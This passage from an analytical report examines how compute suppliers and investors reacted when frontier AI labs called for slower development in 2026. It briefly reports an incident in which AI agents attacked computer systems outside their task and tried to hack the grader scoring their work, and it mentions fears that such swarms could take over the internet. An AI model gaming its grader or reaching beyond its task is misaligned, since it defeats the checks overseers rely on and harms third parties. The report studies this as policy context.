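Guarantors could also gain control of capacity, though probably only if a lab stopped paying its rent. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it didn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) uses Anthropic's leases in Kentucky to argue that such guarantees can also secure rights to the capacity. If a lab paused training but kept paying rent, Google would have no default to act on.

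### A lower valuation

A slowdown that worried investors would make raising money more expensive for a lab. The industry analyst Nick Patience estimates that Anthropic is worth nearly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. If it raised another $100 billion at that value, the new investors would own about 6% of the company. At half the value, they would own about 12%, leaving less for existing shareholders. A falling share price could also make it harder to keep employees, who receive part of their pay in shares.

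Anthropic seems well protected from this for now. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. With the $117 billion added, it could make its contracted payments to suppliers until about the start of 2029, assuming its sales only covered its other costs. A lab that had to raise money every few months would be affected by a fall in its valuation much sooner.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

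Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Rijo reports that the company also says it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules, so Anthropic may have to take costly precautions while it needs rapid growth to pay for compute.

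Anthropic has already lost business over a decision it made partly for safety reasons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

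Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were urging the company to calm the dispute, while Microsoft, another backer, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Microsoft had its own reason to oppose a government order to stop using a supplier's products, because it resells Claude and such an order also threatened resellers. The dispute was over how customers could use existing models, not how fast Anthropic should train new ones.

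Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that the only step Anthropic would take on its own to limit the pace of its model development was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own.

### Microsoft and the firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

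OpenAI's board had a strong legal position. It controlled the nonprofit that governed the company's business. OpenAI had also told investors that its duty to its mission came before their profits, and had advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. *Forbes* reported that some investors hoped Microsoft would help by withholding cloud credits, which made up much of its investment in OpenAI. Microsoft is not known to have withheld credits or publicly threatened to. On Sunday, rather than bring Altman back, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

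Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer later promised to match their pay.

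Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Microsoft received a seat as a nonvoting observer the same month.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more believable. Hundreds of people could leave together and expect the same colleagues, similar pay and plenty of computing power. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology, so the new group could have built on it. The board had the legal right to ignore Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, but it lost control of the company in five days.

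But most of the pressure came through the employees, who had their own reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, the board had barely explained its decision, and the dispute had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft also had some reason to avoid a mass departure, since it would have had to pay hundreds of expensive researchers while its stake in OpenAI lost much of its value.

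The board wasn't trying to slow OpenAI down either. A 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so safety played some part in the dispute.

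If a lab's founders chose a slowdown and most of the staff agreed, a supplier's job offer would attract mainly the employees who disagreed. The same offer would be a much greater threat to a board that ordered a slowdown against the wishes of the founders and staff. Anthropic's founders are therefore in a better position to slow their company than OpenAI's board was in 2023, as long as they keep their researchers' support.

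Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's compute has since weakened. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024. In January 2025 it exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October 2025. OpenAI now has several other suppliers.

But Microsoft kept another kind of leverage in the October 2025 agreement, which gives it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and lets it pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work) alone or with others. If OpenAI paused training, Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's existing models and train more capable ones of its own.

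### What a lab can do in return

Suppliers that depend on a lab can't easily punish it. Anthropic was reportedly the customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion. SpaceX could pressure Anthropic by canceling the agreements, but it would then have to replace about a third of its revenue or bear the cost of using the chips itself. If Amazon withheld promised capacity, it would risk breaching its contract and would hurt a company in which its shares are worth more than the contract's minimum payments.

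Smaller suppliers have even less leverage. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the neocloud Lambda because Lambda missed a lease deadline. Anthropic's contract with another neocloud, Nscale, for up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. Neither company is in a good position to object if Anthropic trains its next model later than planned.

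Google, Amazon and Microsoft are harder to replace. Patience argues that spreading work across several suppliers protects Anthropic but gives the hyperscalers considerable influence over its costs, because they own most of the capacity. They might use it to ask for higher prices in the next contract. They would care less about whether the lab was training models or serving customers than about whether it paid.

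A lab can also find other uses for the chips. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Anthropic could give those customers more capacity during a training pause and earn money from chips it would have to pay for anyway. Some companies may only have wanted more usage at the same price, though, so the survey doesn't show how much extra revenue they would bring.

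The lab could also use the chips for safety research, which brings in little revenue but keeps its researchers working and its suppliers paid. A lab that had promised to slow the development of its models' capabilities would have to show that this research didn't speed it up. For example, methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to customers.

### When the chips go straight to a rival

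A supplier has the least reason to object when it can quickly rent a lab's chips to another customer. Anthropic's return of chips to SpaceX in November 2026 may be an example. If those chips were covered by the agreements in its filing, Anthropic did not yet have the right to cancel, so SpaceX must have agreed to take them back. The supplier avoids a dispute and the lab saves money, but a rival may then use the chips to train its own models.

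Suppose two labs each use 100 units of compute for research. The first lab gives up 50, and the second rents them. By Greenblatt's formula, if labor stays the same, the first lab's progress slows by 27% and the second lab's speeds up by 20% (1.5^0.45 is about 1.20). Their combined pace falls by about 3%. If the second lab was already ahead, the most advanced models would improve 20% faster.

If the first lab kept the 50 units for inference or safety research, the second would stay at its old pace, and their combined pace would fall by about 13%. The first lab would have to be careful about how it sold the extra inference, because taking customers from its rival might free some of the rival's chips for research, though the rival would also have less revenue to pay for those chips.

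The difference is smaller if the second lab could have rented other chips anyway. During a surplus, returned chips would hardly help a rival, but they would sit idle, so the supplier would have good reason to hold the lab to its contract. Suppliers are therefore most likely to let a lab out of its contracts when chips are scarce, which is also when those chips are most valuable to its rivals. During a shortage, a lab that wanted to slow the whole field would do better to keep its chips and go on paying for them.

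## How suppliers responded when lab leaders called for slower development

From September to December 2026, the leaders of several frontier labs called for slower development, and Anthropic postponed a training run. Suppliers could have objected publicly, lobbied against the idea, pressured the labs or done nothing. Their response is the best evidence so far of how they might treat a slowdown, though the labs asked for much less than a compute cap.

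### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The attacks did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

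He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also wants labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", and he wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time to make their models safer.

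These proposals do not require a lab to stop training or buy fewer chips. Outside evaluators would cost a chipmaker nothing. Strict limits on progress could delay chip orders, but Amodei did not say in his three steps how strict the limits should be.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for slower development. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on television on September 29 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before because of safety concerns. Musk's support meant that one of Anthropic's largest suppliers backed the call, since his company SpaceX rents computing power to the lab.

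Soon afterward, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over the leaders' public support for slower development. The subscribers regard that support as an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They therefore count Google among the supporters too. The suit also gave other companies with their own AI models a reason to say nothing.

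### What Huang said, in order

Huang answered Amodei within days at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. He said predictions of catastrophe were made up and irresponsible, according to 龙, but that the parts of the essay about safety should be taken seriously. President Trump phoned in during the session, called the whole thing a hoax and described data centers as the oil of the next 20 to 25 years.

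Accounts differ on whether Huang agreed that it was a hoax. Dina (2026) writes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang did not adopt the word "hoax". 龙 writes that Huang afterwards praised Trump for seeing through the hoax.

Huang also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. He probably said this in mid-September, a few days before he took a much harder line. Dina dates the remark to August but discusses it together with the All-In Summit, where Huang responded to an essay published on September 12.

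On September 18, CBS broadcast part of an interview in which Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he wanted the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry would never ship products before they were ready.

A few days later, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that labs that can't control their models shouldn't ship them. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he also backed auditors for AI in that interview and called the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton irresponsible. That month he also said he wanted no new AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

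Dina considers Huang's call to go as fast as possible the opposite of his earlier advice to pause. But the two statements are compatible if Huang meant that each company should judge its own products and ignore what the others do. A lab that had lost control would then slow down while its rivals carried on.

A slowdown by one lab would suit Nvidia better than a limit on all the labs, because rivals could buy the chips that lab no longer needed. We don't know whether Huang reasoned this way, but his position closely matches his company's interest.

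### Huang's reasons and Nvidia's interest

At the summit, Huang listed predictions he said had failed. People had said that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but there is now more demand for them than ever. Others had said that AI would write 90% of code within 6–12 months, or that half of entry-level jobs would soon disappear. Developers had once considered GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, too dangerous to release.

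This record is a fair reason to distrust precise dates, including Amodei's 6–12 months. The prediction about code is one of the weaker examples, because it was wrong about timing and about other companies but right about the direction. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Failed forecasts also can't refute Amodei's point about Hugging Face, because that incident had already happened.

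Huang also argued that recursive self-improvement is ordinary engineering. A model can collect skills, reflect on its mistakes and learn from data that other models generate. Developers can later retrain it on this experience. He said some people had "weaponized" the term to suggest that AI would spiral out of control. In his view, a company can let AI improve itself internally as long as the company tests the result before release.

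The two men disagree most about that last step. Amodei worries about what an AI system does while a lab is building and testing it, as well as about the finished product. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to get a good score from a grader when they attacked outside systems. A careful check before release would come too late to prevent such an attack, so Huang's answer leaves out an important part of the danger.

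Nvidia has an obvious interest in Huang's conclusion because it depends heavily on data centers. Rules for AI models would also affect it directly, because it develops open models and, according to 龙, has acquired Hugging Face. Huang may well believe what he says, and Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make his argument false. He accepted auditors, so Nvidia probably doesn't oppose every restriction. But auditors wouldn't reduce its sales, so we can infer little from this about how he would respond to a limit that did.

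### The suppliers that said little

Other suppliers said much less than Nvidia did.

| Company or group | Known public response to the call for slower development | White House accord of September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed slowing down and new AI laws | Signed |
| SpaceX | Musk supported slower development | Signed |
| Google | Counted among the supporters in the subscribers' lawsuit | Signed |
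| Microsoft | Published a draft code for its own models, no known position on pacing | Attended the lunch, did not sign |
| Amazon | None known | Its founder attended the lunch, the company did not sign |
| Oracle, AMD and CoreWeave | None known | Did not sign |
| Utilities and lenders | None known | Did not sign |

Suppliers that stayed silent may have had different reasons. A utility may have seen no threat, since it sells the same electricity whatever the labs do with it. CoreWeave had urgent debt problems in October. AMD may have been content to let Nvidia argue for both of them, as Olson's theory would predict. Oracle and Amazon had a commercial reason to say nothing, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among their largest customers.

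Some of these companies may have objected in private. Amazon lobbied privately for the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, according to press reports. But without evidence of private objections, the companies' silence can't count as opposition or support.

Among the silent companies, only Microsoft published anything close to the subject. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal, a technology magazine for educators, reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and that a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

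The code concerns how Microsoft's models behave, not how fast they improve, so Microsoft could follow it fully and still buy twice as many chips. The code may also help sales, since many businesses want to be sure they can stop an AI agent. Still, it shows that a large supplier could take warnings about control seriously without joining Amodei or repeating Huang's criticism of him.

### A one-page accord

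On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives for lunch at the White House. The guests included Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Afterwards, Trump announced a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence".

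The idea for the accord came from Zuckerberg, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) gives a fuller account. Zuckerberg had sat next to Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. He then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent around a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win support for it among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told *Politico* that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

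Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI standards that asks labs for four layers of safety controls. Zuckerberg described internal controls and risk reviews, outside auditors, and boards of directors that would review the auditors' reports. The accord set no penalties or deadlines. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Johnson called it a statement of principles, while Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other.

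Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord and Amodei's proposals overlap only in that both let outsiders check a lab's work. An auditor who visits and reports to the board may learn much less than an evaluator who works inside the lab every day.

The six signatories agreed to deadlines later, at a December 3 meeting with officials. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. These commitments require real work, but a company could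 meet all of them without slowing down.

It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. They may have regarded the accord as a matter for frontier labs, but Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, signed it. Amazon's guest was its founder, who may not have been able to commit the company. Microsoft had just published its own draft code and may have preferred to set its own rules. There is little evidence for any of these explanations.

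Two of the three hyperscalers did not sign the accord, even though Huang was recruiting signatories and the text required almost nothing of them. Whatever their reasons, their absence is evidence against the idea that Nvidia led the suppliers as a group. But the accord also shows that a supplier with access to the president can organize other companies quickly. Within about a week, Huang and Zuckerberg had six companies backing the document, including the two labs that had most prominently called for a slowdown.

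The meeting was less friendly than the announcement. Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings just after they had agreed to sign, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Stan cites. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Of the publicly known incidents, this comes closest to direct pressure on a lab, but nobody is reported to have threatened Anthropic's chip supply or funding.

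### Why Congress passed nothing

Senators blocked an AI safety bill on the same day as the lunch. No supplier is known to have had a part in this.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already said that their separate talks on a bipartisan bill were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he wanted to move forward and was "frustrated". This report appeared several hours before the lunch, so the accord can't have caused the breakdown, although it may have made it easier for Congress to do nothing afterwards.

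Congress faced little pressure from Trump or its own leaders. In mid-September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act on the industry's warnings. After the lunch, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Trump's own reasons seem to reflect structural power. Rugaber and colleagues report that he praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth" and promised never to stifle it. He also warned that data centers might be "forced to go overseas" if local opposition continued. Since he already believed this, no supplier needed to persuade him, although Huang, who sat to his right at the lunch, was well placed to reinforce the belief.

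Trump also rejected a slowdown because of competition with China. The two governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more because the United States was ahead. He might have rejected a slowdown even if AI had added nothing to growth, so it is hard to say how much the suppliers' investment mattered to him.

The suppliers did offer concessions on data center construction, where they had the most to lose that autumn. Trump said the executives agreed to give more support to local schools or to reduce energy costs in towns with data centers. Five weeks later, voters still rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure.

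### What investors did with their money

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could first react on Monday, September 14. A one-day move in share prices would be hard to interpret. Nvidia's shares could fall because investors expected fewer chip orders, feared new laws, or were nervous about technology in general after a warning about AI taking over the internet. If the reason was fewer expected chip orders, shares in Nvidia and the neoclouds should fall much further than shares in utilities or Microsoft, which have other customers.

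The heavy losses in October are also weak evidence of how the calls for slower development affected suppliers, since reports at the time blamed interest rates, debt and delayed listings. *What Does Nvidia Have to Say About Jensen Huang?* (Wright, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares also lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value when Huang resigned in November. A comparison of share prices in early September and late November would reflect all of these events.

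Anthropic's stock market listing is clearer evidence of how investors reacted. The lab raised roughly $117 billion, including the private sale, two months after Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The price buyers paid depends on Anthropic's growth, so they are unlikely to have thought a slowdown would destroy that growth. They may have thought a slowdown was compatible with rising sales, or that the other labs would never agree to one.

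Seven suppliers were among the buyers in the private sale, which is even more informative because any that wanted to punish Anthropic for the essay could have stayed out. Even Nvidia put more money into Anthropic, although Huang had called the lab's warnings irresponsible. Some of these companies may have felt they had to invest to keep a valuable customer, but that also suggests they cared more about Anthropic's orders than about Amodei's opinions.

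Nvidia also kept adding to its supply commitments that autumn and raised its growth forecast. It probably started negotiating some of these purchases before September, so they aren't purely a response to Amodei. Still, if Nvidia had expected the labs to cut their orders soon, it would have tried to limit its commitments.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic went further than its September promise and delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay in his second essay on November 30 and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

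No supplier is known to have objected, and they had little reason to. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic uses about $4.6 billion worth of computing power in six weeks, but its minimum payments continue during the delay, and smaller experiments can keep many of the chips busy. The seven companies in the private sale had also already agreed to buy their shares by then.

If the pause in releases lasts, it could matter more to suppliers than the training delay. Customers might move to OpenAI or Google for a better model, which would leave Anthropic with less revenue to pay for its later contracts. These effects would not have been visible within a few days of the announcement.

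The six-week delay may not slow AI much. In Lifland's reaction to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days, or 5–7% of its length. An effect that small is plausible because pretraining is only one stage of development, Anthropic's other research continues, and rival labs haven't stopped. If the estimate is roughly right, suppliers had no reason to spend money or risk goodwill fighting the decision.

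### One loud opponent and many quiet suppliers

Suppliers are not known to have opposed capability pacing together or put pressure on any supplier that broke ranks, as a bloc would have. Nvidia opposed it loudly, most of the others said nothing, and Musk supported it. There is no sign that Nvidia withheld chips from him.

Huang's work on the accord is the best evidence that suppliers act as a bloc, but the group he helped organize was mostly AI developers. Nvidia, Google and SpaceX are also suppliers, though Google and SpaceX train frontier models, so they would have had reason to sign anyway. No utility, lender, neocloud or other chipmaker signed.

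Zuckerberg's opposition also makes it harder to explain resistance to a slowdown by companies' sales to the labs. Meta buys computing power on a huge scale but is not a major supplier to the labs that called for a slowdown, yet Zuckerberg distanced the company from those calls. Like Huang, he has largely dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Musk, by contrast, supplies Anthropic and supported slower development. A company's views about AI, its rivalry with other labs and its relations with the White House may have mattered as much as its sales to the labs.

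With Huang beside the president and Congress already stalled, a utility or lender would have gained little by joining in, even if it agreed with Nvidia. The evidence that there was no active campaign across the supply chain is therefore stronger than the evidence that suppliers wouldn't join one.

The labs' requests were also too mild to test whether suppliers would resist a slowdown. Nobody who could impose a compute cap proposed one, so Microsoft never had to choose between its stated commitment to human control and $677 billion of contracted revenue.
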